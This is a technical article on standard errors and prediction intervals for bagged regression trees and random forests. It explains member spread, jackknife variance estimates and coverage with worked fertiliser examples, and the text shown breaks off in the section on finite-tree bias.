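# Prediction intervals for ensembles of regression trees: standard errors from bootstrap members and the limits of normal-quantile intervals

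## Bagged regression trees and the four things an interval can cover

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a statistical forecasting method that averages the predictions of many versions of one model, each fitted to a different random resample of the same data. The model is usually a regression tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors that ends in a number. Researchers have used averaged trees to predict house prices, ozone levels, the fuel consumption of cars and the properties of new materials. The method is accurate and needs little tuning, but it produces only a single number for each prediction, with no margin of error.

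The trees contain information about that margin, and statisticians have several ways of computing a standard error from them. The usual next step is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and call the result a 95% interval. Whether the interval actually has 95% coverage depends on the quantity the user wants inside it. There are at least four candidates, which are easiest to tell apart in an example small enough to work by hand.

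### Growing one tree

In an invented example, six plots of land received 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units of fertiliser and yielded 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 tonnes respectively.

The tree starts with all six plots in one group, whose mean yield is 6. The algorithm tries every possible cut on dose. For each cut it adds up the squared distances between the yields and the mean of their own side. With no cut the sum is 58. Cutting between plots 3 and 4 brings it down to 4, and the next best cuts leave 21.25. So the tree asks whether the dose is at most 3.5, halfway between the two plots, and ends in two groups, or leaves: plots 1 to 3 with mean 3, and plots 4 to 6 with mean 9. A new plot with dose $x$ gets the mean outcome of the leaf $L(x)$ it falls into:

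$$t(x) = \frac{1}{|L(x)|}\sum_{i \in L(x)} Y_i$$

One split is enough here, but real software repeats the search inside each leaf. *Random Forest Prediction Intervals* (Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard algorithm step by step. Splitting stops when a leaf holds no more than a chosen number of cases or has no variation left.

The forecast for a new plot with a dose of 3.4 is 3. If we delete plot 3 and grow the tree again, the best cut falls between plots 2 and 4, at a dose of 3, and the forecast for the same new plot jumps to 9. Bagging reduces this kind of instability.

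### Averaging over resamples

A bootstrap sample consists of n draws, with replacement, from the n cases available. Some cases turn up twice or more and others not at all. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed growing one tree on each of B such samples and averaging their predictions. With B = 3, the six plots might give this:

| Plots drawn | Cut at dose | Leaf for dose 3.4 | Forecast |
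|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3 |

The bagged forecast is (3 + 9 + 3)/3 = 5.

Breiman tested bagging on five regression data sets, using 25 trees for each and repeating every comparison 100 times. Mean squared error on test cases was 21% to 46% lower than with a single tree. On Boston house prices, it fell from 20.0 to 11.6. If one could average trees over many independent training sets, the squared error of the averaged prediction would equal the mean squared error of a single tree minus the variance between trees. Bagging approximates this by resampling the one available training set. It helps when the trees vary a lot, but it can slightly worsen a method that was already stable.

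Trees grown on resamples of the same data are still similar, and averaging similar trees does little to reduce variance. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, which makes the trees differ more by choosing each cut from a new random subset of the predictors. If the farmer had also recorded rainfall and soil acidity, some cuts could not use dose. If the subset contains every predictor, the forest is an ordinary bagged ensemble.

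For trees that are right on average over the population, Breiman proved that the forest's mean squared error is at most the average tree's error times the correlation between the residuals of two trees. On the Boston data his estimates were 26.3 for the tree error and 0.45 for the correlation. Their product is 11.8, and the estimated error of the forest was 11.6. On test cases the forest's error was 10.2, against 11.4 for bagging. (The cuts in that experiment used random combinations of two predictors, a variant of the usual recipe.)

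Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* that a random forest is a noisy version of a bagged ensemble whose base tree already averages over the random choice of predictors, so the same standard error formulas work for both bagged trees and random forests.

### The forecast as a weighted average

Each tree's forecast is an average of training outcomes, so the ensemble's forecast is a weighted average of those outcomes. In the first tree, plots 1, 2 and 3 each have weight 1/3. In the second, plots 4, 5 and 6 each have weight 1/3. In the third, plot 2 has weight 1/2 because it was drawn twice, while plots 1 and 3 each have weight 1/4. Averaging over the three trees gives weights of 7/36, 10/36 and 7/36 for plots 1 to 3, and 4/36 for each of the others. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average of the six yields is 5.

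Cases that often share a leaf with the new case get most of the weight. Wager and Athey (2017), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, therefore describe forests as nearest-neighbour methods with an adaptive measure of nearness. Leaves can be narrow in directions where the outcome changes fast and wide elsewhere.

The forecast's variance can't be calculated by treating the weights as fixed, because the weights depend on where the cuts go, which depends on the outcomes. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. For example, suppose plot 3 had yielded 8 tonnes instead of 4. With fixed weights, the forecast at dose 3.4 from the single tree grown on all six plots would rise from 3 to 4.33. But when the tree is regrown with the new yield, the cut moves to 2.5 and the forecast becomes 8.75.

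### Out-of-bag predictions

A single draw misses a given case with probability 1 − 1/n. The n draws are independent, so the whole bootstrap sample misses it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. The logarithm of this is

$$n\ln(1-1/n) = -1 - \frac{1}{2n} - \dots$$

which tends to −1, so the probability tends to 1/e, or about 0.368. Convergence is quick: the value is 0.335 for six cases and 0.366 for a hundred. In a large ensemble, then, about 36.8% of the trees have never seen any particular case.

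Those trees can forecast the case as if it were new, and the average of their forecasts is the out-of-bag prediction. In the table above, only the first tree omitted plot 5. That tree's upper leaf holds plot 4 twice and plot 6 once, with mean 8.67, so the out-of-bag error for plot 5 is 9 − 8.67 = 0.33. Plots 1, 2 and 6 appear in all three samples, so they have no out-of-bag prediction. With 1,000 trees, each plot would have a few hundred trees that omitted it.

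Breiman found no improvement in accuracy when he used bootstrap samples twice the size of the data, which omit only about 14% of cases instead of over a third. He tried this after a reader raised the concern that leaving out over a third might be wasteful.

Out-of-bag errors are a reasonable but inexact estimate of errors on new cases. Zhang and colleagues note that each comes from n − 1 training cases and roughly 0.368B trees instead of n and B. With few trees, out-of-bag errors therefore somewhat overstate the ensemble's error. The difference shrinks as n and B grow. Some of the best prediction intervals use these errors directly.

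### Four targets

The table lists, in order of distance, the quantities that the value 5 at dose 3.4 could be a forecast of. The second value is calculated exactly from the six plots, then rounded. The last three are assumptions because nobody can compute them from the data.

| Quantity at dose 3.4 | Value | Error that separates it from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from three trees | 5.00 | |
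| Forecast from infinitely many trees, same data | 4.66 | Monte Carlo error |
| Expected ensemble prediction | 5.10 | Sampling error |
| Conditional mean | 5.60 | Bias |
| Yield of one new plot | 6.90 | Outcome noise |

**Infinitely many trees.** Six plots allow 6⁶ = 46,656 equally likely bootstrap samples, and averaging the tree forecasts over all of them gives 4.66. Three trees happened to give 5. The difference is Monte Carlo error, which depends on the samples the computer drew and vanishes as B grows. The full average can't be computed for realistic data, because a hundred cases have about 10²⁹ different subsets of size fifty. *Measuring the Algorithmic Convergence of Randomized Ensembles* (Lopes, Wu and Lee, 2019) examines whether an ensemble with a given B is close enough to the infinite one. More trees do help on average, since *On the asymptotics of random forests* (2014) includes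 a proof that the infinite forest has lower expected squared error than a finite one. An interval for this target accounts only for Monte Carlo error, which more computing time would reduce.

**The expected ensemble prediction.** Another season with six other plots would have produced different trees and a different prediction from 4.66. The expected ensemble prediction is the average prediction over all such training sets, and the sampling variance is the variance around that average. Most of the theory of standard errors for forests is about this variance. Mentch and Hooker (2015), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, centre their intervals on the expected prediction, "and not necessarily" on the true regression function. RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of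 Bagging*, also build intervals for the expected prediction rather than the conditional mean, because intervals for the conditional mean require further arguments about bias and about how the trees grow.

"Other training sets" usually means sets with new predictor values and new outcomes. O'Connell instead holds the predictor values fixed and redraws only the outcomes, as if the farmer used the same six doses every year, so his variance leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of doses.

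The **conditional mean** is the true average yield of all plots with dose 3.4. The expected prediction can miss it because a leaf mixes plots with different doses. If yield rises with dose, a leaf holding plots 1 to 3 predicts too little for 3.4, and a leaf holding plots 4 to 6 predicts too much. These errors need not cancel. Adding trees does not reduce the resulting bias. More data may reduce it, but the standard error shrinks too, so the bias can remain large relative to the interval's width. Mentch and Hooker require the ensemble to approach the conditional mean at a rate of $\sqrt{n}$ or faster before they treat their intervals as valid for it, and they warn that this rate is hard to establish, for instance near the edge of the data. Wager and Athey obtained intervals centred on the conditional mean by changing the algorithm. Their trees use subsamples, drawn without replacement and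 smaller than the data set. The trees are also "honest", which can mean using one part of the subsample to choose the cuts and another to compute the leaf averages.

**A new outcome**, such as the yield of one plot with dose 3.4, will differ from the average for such plots because of weather, soil and other unrecorded factors. This noise remains even if the conditional mean is known exactly.

Write $\hat\theta_B$ for the forecast, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, $b$ for the bias, $V$ for the sampling variance and $M$ for the variance between trees grown on the same data, averaged over training sets. If the new case is independent of the training data, the four errors are uncorrelated and

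$$E\big[(Y-\hat\theta_B)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + b^2 + V + \frac{M}{B}$$

with every term taken at the same point $x$. O'Connell gives a formula of this shape for the variance of the prediction error, with terms for noise, for finite B and for the part that survives infinite averaging. Being a variance, it has no $b^2$ in it. The user of a forecast faces all four terms.

### Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and coverage

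A confidence interval is meant to cover a fixed quantity, here the expected ensemble prediction or the conditional mean, while a prediction interval is meant to cover a single new outcome, including its noise.

For either kind, coverage is the share of intervals that contain their target, which depends on what one averages over. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four versions for prediction intervals. Marginal coverage averages over training sets and new cases. Pointwise coverage fixes the predictor values, say at dose 3.4, and averages over the rest. Each has a counterpart that also fixes the training set, and these counterparts are the relevant versions for someone who has fitted one forest and will keep using it. A method with correct marginal coverage can still serve some users badly, since 99% coverage on half the cases and 91% on the other half averages to 95%.

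The normal-quantile interval is the forecast plus and minus a multiple of a standard error,

$$\hat\theta_B(x) \pm z\,\hat\sigma(x)$$

where $z$ = 1.96 for 95%, because a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Here $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard error, not the standard deviation of the noise. In Wager and colleagues this formula appears in a footnote. Their paper is about estimating the standard error, by two jackknife methods, and the variance they estimate is $V$, the sampling variance of the infinite ensemble. The footnote accordingly calls the result a confidence interval.

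Wager and colleagues' first example shows how much this differs from a prediction interval. They trained a forest on 314 cars to predict miles per gallon and plotted its forecasts for 78 others with bars of one standard error. The bars generally did not reach the line where forecast equals outcome. They suggest this is because of residual noise that a forest with these predictors cannot explain.

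Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the ensemble's standard error is 0.5, everything is normal and there is no bias. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors, or ±0.98, contains the expected prediction 95% of the time and a new outcome about 37% of the time. To cover 95% of new outcomes, it would have to be ±4.04. Collecting more data lowers the coverage of new outcomes further, to about 19% if the standard error halves.

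Folie and Hutchinson (2022), in *Multivariate Prediction Intervals for Random Forests*, cite six works that used jackknife standard errors as if they gave prediction intervals, sometimes with poor results. They also quote a remark about the "general overconfidence" of the jackknife-based methods from a separate study in which an algorithm used such errors to choose its next experiments.

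## What the spread of the trees' predictions measures

In the fertiliser example, three trees forecast 3, 9 and 3 tonnes for a plot with dose 3.4. The standard deviation of these forecasts, called the member spread, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(3-5)^2+(9-5)^2+(3-5)^2}{2}} = \sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$$

Any bagged ensemble gives the spread of its trees' predictions at every point with almost no extra work, and three shortcuts for turning it into a 95% interval are common. The first adds and subtracts 1.96 times the spread from the ensemble's prediction. The second divides the spread by √B before multiplying by 1.96, as one would for the average of B independent measurements. The third takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the trees' predictions, without assuming a normal distribution.

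These shortcuts can give very different intervals. With three trees, using the raw spread gives 5 ± 6.79, and dividing it by √3 gives 5 ± 3.92. With 500 trees and the same spread, the first interval is still ±6.79, but dividing by √500 narrows the second to ±0.30.

### Where people use the shortcuts

Software makes the member spread easy to get. The MATLAB function documented in MathWorks' *predict* returns the standard deviation of the trees' responses along with each forecast. In *random forest predicted variance*, a thread on the forum for the data-analysis program KNIME, Haseeb23 asked how the program calculated some very large values in the variance column. The answer was that the column holds the variance of the individual trees' predictions, which is the member spread squared.

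Researchers also use the standard deviation of the trees' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *AutoTandemML* (2025) calculates it across 150 trees, as the predictive uncertainty of a forest that helps choose new training cases. *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) reports it as the uncertainty of each forecast. In *mlr3mbo*, Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026) list it among "more or less heuristic" options for Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses a model's uncertainty to decide which experiment to run next. In some versions of that search, the user multiplies the uncertainty by a constant they choose, which can correct an error of scale, but a 95% interval has no such constant to adjust.

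*Explainable Machine Learning with Optimized Tree-Based Models and Statistical Validation*, which predicts the wear of steel, puts a band of 1.96·σ/√n around a random forest's predictions and treats a narrow band as a sign of reliability. If σ is the member spread and n is the number of trees, the band would be narrow for any large forest, whether or not its predictions are reliable.

Health research often uses percentiles of the individual trees' predictions as prediction intervals. *Machine-learning framework for conditional estimation and scenario-based projection of the heat index* uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% prediction interval, with a warning that the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty about the future climate. *Stratifying and predicting progression to acute liver failure during the early phase* also derives its 95% prediction interval from the individual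 trees' predictions. *A reproducible ensemble machine learning approach to forecast dengue outbreaks* does the same with 100 trees, and adds the important condition that every leaf must hold exactly one value.

### The variance of an average of correlated trees

Suppose we could repeat the whole exercise many times, with a new training set and new resamples each time. At a fixed point, each tree's prediction would have some variance $v$, and any two trees from the same ensemble would have some correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $B$ variances, each equal to $v$, and $B(B-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho v$, so

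$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_B) = \frac{Bv + B(B-1)\rho v}{B^2} = \rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{B}$$

The second term vanishes as B grows, but the first does not. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) uses this formula to explain Breiman's idea of making the trees less alike. Once B is large, lowering $\rho$ is the main way left to reduce the variance without making the individual trees more stable. Dividing the spread by √B would give the correct standard error of the average if $\rho$ were zero.

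O'Connell writes the same variance in a form that is closer to what a user can compute. Split each tree's prediction into two parts:

$$t_b = \hat\theta_\infty + e_b$$

Here $\hat\theta_\infty$ is the forecast that infinitely many trees would give on the same data, and $e_b$ is the individual tree's departure from it. The computer draws each resample independently, so once the data are fixed, the departures are independent and average zero. Averaging B trees leaves $\hat\theta_\infty$ alone and divides the variance of the departures by B:

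$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_B) = V + \frac{M}{B}$$

$V$ is again the sampling variance, and $M$ is the variance between trees grown on the same data, or within-ensemble variance. Comparing the two formulas gives $V = \rho v$ and $M = (1-\rho)v$. O'Connell calls the variance that remains after averaging infinitely many trees the covariance floor. His floor is on average no larger than $V$ because he holds the predictor values fixed, but the algebra is the same.

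The member spread estimates $\sqrt{M}$. It is computed from each tree's prediction minus the ensemble's average, so $\hat\theta_\infty$ cancels. If a different season's data had moved all 500 trees up by two tonnes, the forecast would be two tonnes higher but the spread would be the same. The spread therefore does not directly measure $V$, and growing more trees only makes the estimate of $M$ more precise.

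For the same reason, $\rho$ can't be measured directly from a single fitted forest. Hastie and colleagues warn that it is easy to confuse $\rho$ with the correlation between the fitted trees of one ensemble. Given the training data, the covariance between two trees' predictions at a point is zero. $\rho$ arises because the two predictions would change together if the training data changed.

O'Connell checked the formula by simulation. He fixed the predictor values of 400 cases, drew 300 sets of outcomes and grew forests of different sizes on each. As B increased, the variance of the forecast levelled off within 1.3% of a floor he estimated separately from pairs of 8,000-tree forests. He also proved that the floor is above zero whenever at least one case with a noisy outcome has some chance of getting weight in the forecast, which is true of practically every real data set.

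### Why the raw spread looks like a standard error

Statisticians routinely use the standard deviation of bootstrap results as a standard error, and for many estimates this works. For example, if we compute the mean of each of many bootstrap samples, the standard deviation of those means is a good estimate of the standard error of the original mean. Averaging the bootstrap means gives back the original mean, so bagging does not change the estimate.

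With many trees, the ratio of the member spread to the correct standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{V}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

which equals 1 only when $\rho = 1/2$. For bootstrapped means, Hastie and colleagues give a correlation of $n/(2n-1)$, or about one half. For bootstrapped trees they call 0.05 or lower typical. At 0.05 the member spread is √19, or about 4.4, times the standard error of the ensemble.

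Wager and colleagues identify the squared spread of the trees' predictions as the standard bootstrap estimate of the variance of a single tree grown on the full data. An interval of ±1.96 times the spread around the average of hundreds of trees therefore uses the uncertainty of one tree instead of the uncertainty of the average.

### Why the trees stay correlated

The trees are trained on overlapping data, because two bootstrap samples both contain any given case about 40% of the time. But a shared case contributes directly to both trees' predictions for a new case only if it falls in the new case's leaf in both trees.

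The three fertiliser trees illustrate this. At dose 3.4, plots 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 1/3 each in the first tree and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the third. Suppose every yield has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the weights as fixed. The covariance between two trees is then the sum over plots of one tree's weight times the other's, times $\sigma^2$:

$$\left(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14\right)\sigma^2 = \tfrac13\sigma^2$$

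The two trees' variances are $\tfrac13\sigma^2$ and $\tfrac38\sigma^2$, so their correlation is 0.94. The second tree puts all its weight on plots 4, 5 and 6, so by this calculation it has no correlation with the first, even though plots 1, 2, 4 and 6 appear in both samples. In reality the weights also depend on the yields, which adds dependence. The value of $\rho$ reflects all such pairs.

The overlap between resamples matters more when the trees make similar cuts. If yield truly jumps somewhere between 3 and 4 units of fertiliser, most trees will cut near there. The new plot then falls in much the same leaf each time, and the cases that two trees share contribute to both predictions.

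O'Connell also argues that similar cuts produce covariance even between trees with no case in common. This doesn't seem to follow from his assumptions. He holds the predictor values fixed and treats the outcomes of different cases as independent, so two trees grown on fixed, separate sets of cases make independent predictions. The predictions may be similar on average because both are close to the same conditional mean, but positive covariance would require one to tend to be high when the other is.

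### Changing the number of candidate predictors

The number of candidate predictors at each split of a random forest affects both $\rho$ and $v$. O'Connell shows that with $p$ predictors and $q$ candidates per split, two trees' candidate lists share $q^2/p$ predictors on average. With eight predictors, the average is 8 for an ordinary bagged ensemble, 2 with four candidates and 1/8 with one. When trees share fewer candidates, they make fewer identical cuts, which lowers $\rho$. But a tree with few candidates must often split on a poor predictor, which can make its predictions more variable.

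Wager and colleagues measured both effects on the California housing data, which has 20,460 cases and eight predictors. They grew forests with one to eight candidate predictors per split and estimated each forest's average sampling variance with a jackknife method. The correlation between trees rose with the number of candidates, while the variance of a single tree rose sharply when there were very few. The product $\rho v$ was therefore high at both ends and lowest at four candidates. The out-of-bag error was lowest at five, so nearly the same setting was best for variance and accuracy.

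Results differ in other data. Hastie and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended equally on 50 predictors, and drew 500 training sets of 100 cases. The variance of a single tree stayed near 1.9 over much of the range of candidate counts. Using fewer candidates therefore reduced the ensemble's sampling variance, because it lowered the correlation between trees, but it also increased the bias. The floor was also lower with fewer candidates in O'Connell's simulation with ten predictors.

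The simulation by Hastie and colleagues also shows a problem with using the raw spread as a standard error. As the number of candidates fell, the within-ensemble variance $M$ rose while the sampling variance $V$ fell, so the spread widened as the forecast became more stable.

### A numerical example

Keep the within-ensemble variance of 12 from the three fertiliser trees, but now suppose that there are 500 trees, that the floor is 4 and that the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single tree then has variance 4 + 12 = 16, and the correlation between trees is 4/16 = 0.25. The variance of the forecast is

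$$4 + \frac{12}{500} = 4.024$$

so its standard error is 2.006. For a new outcome, noise brings the variance of the forecast error to 25 + 4.024 = 29.024. The table assumes that everything is normal and that there is no bias.

| What 1.96 multiplies | Half-width | Coverage of the expected ensemble prediction | Coverage of a new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member spread divided by √B | 0.30 | 12% | 4.5% |
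| Correct standard error | 3.93 | 95% | 53% |
| Raw member spread | 6.79 | 99.9% | 79% |
| Standard error combined with outcome noise | 10.56 | almost 100% | 95% |

An interval based on the raw spread of the trees' predictions is too wide for the expected ensemble prediction and too narrow for a new outcome. One paper could therefore be right to call the interval conservative, based on tests against the expected prediction, and another right to call it overconfident, based on tests against new outcomes.

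An interval based on the spread divided by √B covers the forecast that infinitely many trees would give on the same data 95% of the time. That makes it useful for deciding whether 500 trees are enough. They are enough here, because the Monte Carlo variance is 0.024 and the floor is 4, so more trees would hardly change the total. For any other target, the interval's coverage gets worse as trees are added. It covers the expected ensemble prediction 36% of the time with 50 trees, 12% with 500 and about 4% with 5,000. O'Connell gives the same warning about prediction intervals that use only the Monte Carlo variance.

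An interval based on the raw spread doesn't have this problem when B is large, but it covers new outcomes at the intended rate only by chance. With the other numbers unchanged, it would cover 95% of them if the noise had a standard deviation of 2.8, and 99.8% if the standard deviation were 1. In a real forest the other numbers would change too, because noise in the training outcomes makes the trees disagree. How much the noise affects the spread depends on how many cases each leaf averages.

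### Percentiles and the size of the leaves

If the trees' predictions at a point are roughly normal, their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie about 1.96 member spreads from the forecast. In the example above, the percentile interval would be close to ±6.79 and would have the same coverage as the raw spread. Unlike a symmetric interval, percentiles can follow a lopsided distribution. But they still describe the distribution of single trees' predictions on one data set, and $\hat\theta_\infty$ is the same for all of those trees.

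The distribution of the trees' predictions resembles the distribution of outcomes in one situation, which Bayley and Falessi (2018) describe in *Optimizing Prediction Intervals by Tuning Random Forest via Meta-Validation*. When trees grow until each leaf holds a single outcome, each tree predicts the outcome of one training case. The predictions are then a sample of outcomes from cases similar to the new one, and their percentiles estimate the percentiles of a new outcome.

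Suppose that twenty training cases have the same conditional mean and noise variance $\sigma^2$ as the new case, and that the forest gives them equal weight, regardless of their outcomes. With one case per leaf, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a large forest's tree predictions are the lowest and highest of the twenty outcomes. A new outcome is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it falls between the lowest and highest with probability 19/21, or about 90%.

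Now suppose each tree averages five of the twenty cases, picked at random. The forecast is still the mean of all twenty, and the distribution of the new outcome is unchanged. But averaging within the leaves removes most of the noise from the trees' predictions, so the expected squared member spread drops from $0.95\sigma^2$ to $0.15\sigma^2$. The percentile interval then covers only a little over half of new outcomes if the noise is normal. This matters in practice because leaf size differs between software settings. Hastie and colleagues report a recommended minimum node size of five for regression, while the scikit-learn settings that Bayley and Falessi list allow leaves with one case.

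Bayley and Falessi tested percentile intervals on records of 363 software releases, predicting the number of defects found after each release. They trained 1,000 fully grown trees on the earlier two-thirds of the releases and tested them on the last 119. Intervals with nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99% covered 89%, 95% and 98%. From this data set and another on web projects, they conclude that the default forest is "frequently unreliable", but they count any coverage below the nominal level as a failure. With 119 test cases, a coverage of 90% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so 89% is no evidence of a fault. These results, which apply to fully grown trees, are good for such a simple method.

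The number of trees also matters more for percentiles than for an average. With 100 trees, as in the dengue forecasts, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme predictions.

One way to reduce the dependence on leaf size is to put back the variation that the leaf averages remove. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) has each tree report both the mean and the variance of the outcomes in its leaf, and computes

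$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of the leaf means across trees} + \text{average variance within leaves}$$

With five of the twenty cases in each leaf, the two terms average $0.15\sigma^2$ and $0.80\sigma^2$. Their sum, $0.95\sigma^2$, is the same as with one case per leaf. scikit-optimize's *Source code for skopt.learning.forest* contains the same calculation, and Becker and colleagues list it among their options. The result approximates the variance of outcomes near the new case, so it is a rough basis for a prediction interval but much too large as the squared standard error of the ensemble.

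Another approach keeps the raw spread but corrects its scale using cases not used to fit the forest. *NASA's ECOSTRESS satellite reveals widespread midday depression in ecosystem evapotranspiration* describes a forest of 100 trees fitted to 80% of the training data. For each case in the other 20%, the researchers divided the absolute forecast error by the spread of the trees' predictions, and they used these ratios to choose one scaling factor for all intervals. The spread then only has to indicate where errors are likely to be larger, because the held-out errors determine the overall width of the intervals.

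## Standard errors from the trees already grown: the two jackknife methods

The member spread leaves out the sampling variance $V$ because every tree in an ensemble draws on the same training data. But each tree uses a different resample of those data, which omits about a third of the cases. We can estimate how much a case affects the forecast by comparing trees that drew it often with trees that omitted it. Two methods combine these effects to estimate $V$ without growing new trees. They only require storing each tree's prediction and the number of times each case appears in its resample.

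Both methods descend from the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate n times, leaving out one case each time, and derives a variance from how much the results differ. Efron (1992), in *Jackknife-After-Bootstrap Standard Errors and Influence Functions*, showed how to do this from existing bootstrap results without further resampling. The infinitesimal jackknife, a variant Louis Jaeckel proposed in 1972, changes the weight of each case very slightly instead of removing it. Efron (2014), in *Estimation and Accuracy After Model Selection*, derived a simple formula that applies this variant to averages over bootstrap samples, in order to get standard errors for regressions where the form of the model is also chosen from the data. Wager and colleagues (2014) applied both methods to random forests and derived corrections for ensembles with too few trees.

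### The jackknife-after-bootstrap

To apply the ordinary jackknife to a bagged ensemble, we would have to delete case i, grow a new ensemble on the other n − 1 cases, and repeat this for every i. But a bootstrap sample that happens to omit case i is already a sample from the other n − 1 cases. The average prediction of the trees that omitted case i, written $\hat\theta_{(-i)}$, is therefore close to what an ensemble without that case would have predicted. The calculation at a point has three steps:

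1. For each case i, average the predictions of the trees that omitted it.
2. Subtract the forecast of the whole ensemble.
3. Square the n differences, add them up and multiply by (n − 1)/n.

$$\hat V_J = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_{(-i)}-\hat\theta_B\big)^2$$

*A Comparison of Resampling and Recursive Partitioning Methods in Random Forest* (2017) presents this formula alongside the one for the ordinary jackknife. The two formulas have the same form and differ only in where the leave-one-out values come from.

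The jackknife adds the squared differences rather than averaging them because each difference approximates the contribution of a single case, and the variance of a sum of independent contributions is the sum of their variances. We can check the scale using the sample mean. Leaving out outcome $y_i$ changes the mean by $(\bar y-y_i)/(n-1)$. Squaring these changes, adding them and multiplying the sum by $(n-1)/n$ gives the textbook squared standard error of a mean, $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance.

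### The infinitesimal jackknife

The jackknife-after-bootstrap uses only whether each tree's bootstrap sample included a case, while the infinitesimal jackknife uses how many times the sample included it.

Suppose we make case i slightly more likely in each draw, by moving a small share ε of the total probability to it. A resample that contains the case $N_i$ times then becomes more or less likely by the factor

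$$\big(1+(n-1)\varepsilon\big)^{N_i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-N_i} \approx 1+n\varepsilon(N_i-1)$$

The average prediction over all resamples therefore changes by nε times the covariance between $N_i$ and the tree's prediction. The general formula for the infinitesimal jackknife squares these rates of change, adds them and divides by n². The factors of n cancel, which leaves

$$\hat V_{IJ} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i^2, \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(N_{bi}-1)(t_b-\hat\theta_B)$$

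where $N_{bi}$ is the number of times resample b contains case i and $t_b$ is the prediction of tree b. If trees that drew a case more often tend to predict higher or lower, the case is influential. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) applies the same reasoning to clinical trials, with patients as the cases.

Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021), in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derived the formula in a more familiar way, using a linear regression that predicts each tree's forecast from its n draw counts. If the ensemble contains every possible bootstrap sample, the variance of the fitted values equals $\hat V_{IJ}$. The estimate is then the squared member spread multiplied by the regression's R², so it can't exceed the squared member spread. Efron had proved this upper bound geometrically. The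 method must therefore underestimate $V$ on average wherever the correlation between trees is above one half, because $V$ is then larger than the within-ensemble variance $M$.

### A calculation with 27 resamples

To check both formulas by hand, keep only plots 2, 3 and 4 of the fertiliser example, with doses 2, 3 and 4 and yields 3, 4 and 8. Allow each tree one cut, and predict the yield at dose 3.4. Three cases have 3³ = 27 equally likely bootstrap samples, which fall into ten groups:

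| Times drawn: plots 2, 3, 4 | Number of samples | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

The forecast of the complete ensemble is 132/27 = 4.89.

Eight samples omit plot 2, and their average forecast is 4.5. The eight that omit plot 3 average 7.375, and the eight that omit plot 4 average 3.875. The jackknife-after-bootstrap gives

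$$\hat V_J = \tfrac23\left(0.39^2+2.49^2+1.01^2\right) = 4.91$$

For the infinitesimal jackknife, multiply each forecast by the number of times the sample contains the plot, minus one, and average over the 27 samples. The covariances are 6/27, −27/27 and 21/27, so

$$\hat V_{IJ} = 0.22^2+1.00^2+0.78^2 = 1.65$$

The standard error is 2.2 by the jackknife-after-bootstrap and 1.3 by the infinitesimal jackknife. Plot 3 has the most influence in both calculations, because the forecast usually jumps to 8 when that plot is missing. The variance between trees (the squared member spread) is 3.45, and the draw counts explain 48% of it. The two variance estimates differ by a factor of about three partly because there are only three cases, but the jackknife-after-bootstrap also tends to give the larger estimate in bigger data sets.

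### Why the formulas also work for random forests

In a random forest, the candidate predictors for each split are chosen at random, independently of the draw counts. This adds noise to each tree's prediction but does not change the prediction's covariance with the counts or the average over all trees that omit a given case. Wager and colleagues point out that the noise therefore has no effect on either estimate when there are infinitely many trees.

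With finitely many trees, the extra noise makes both estimates less precise. It also increases the spread among the ensemble members. The corrections below use that spread, so they need no change for random forests.

### Too few trees make both estimates too large

A real ensemble contains only a small fraction of the possible resamples, so each estimated covariance $C_i$ has some Monte Carlo error. These errors can be positive or negative, but their squares are all positive, so they add up over the n cases instead of cancelling.

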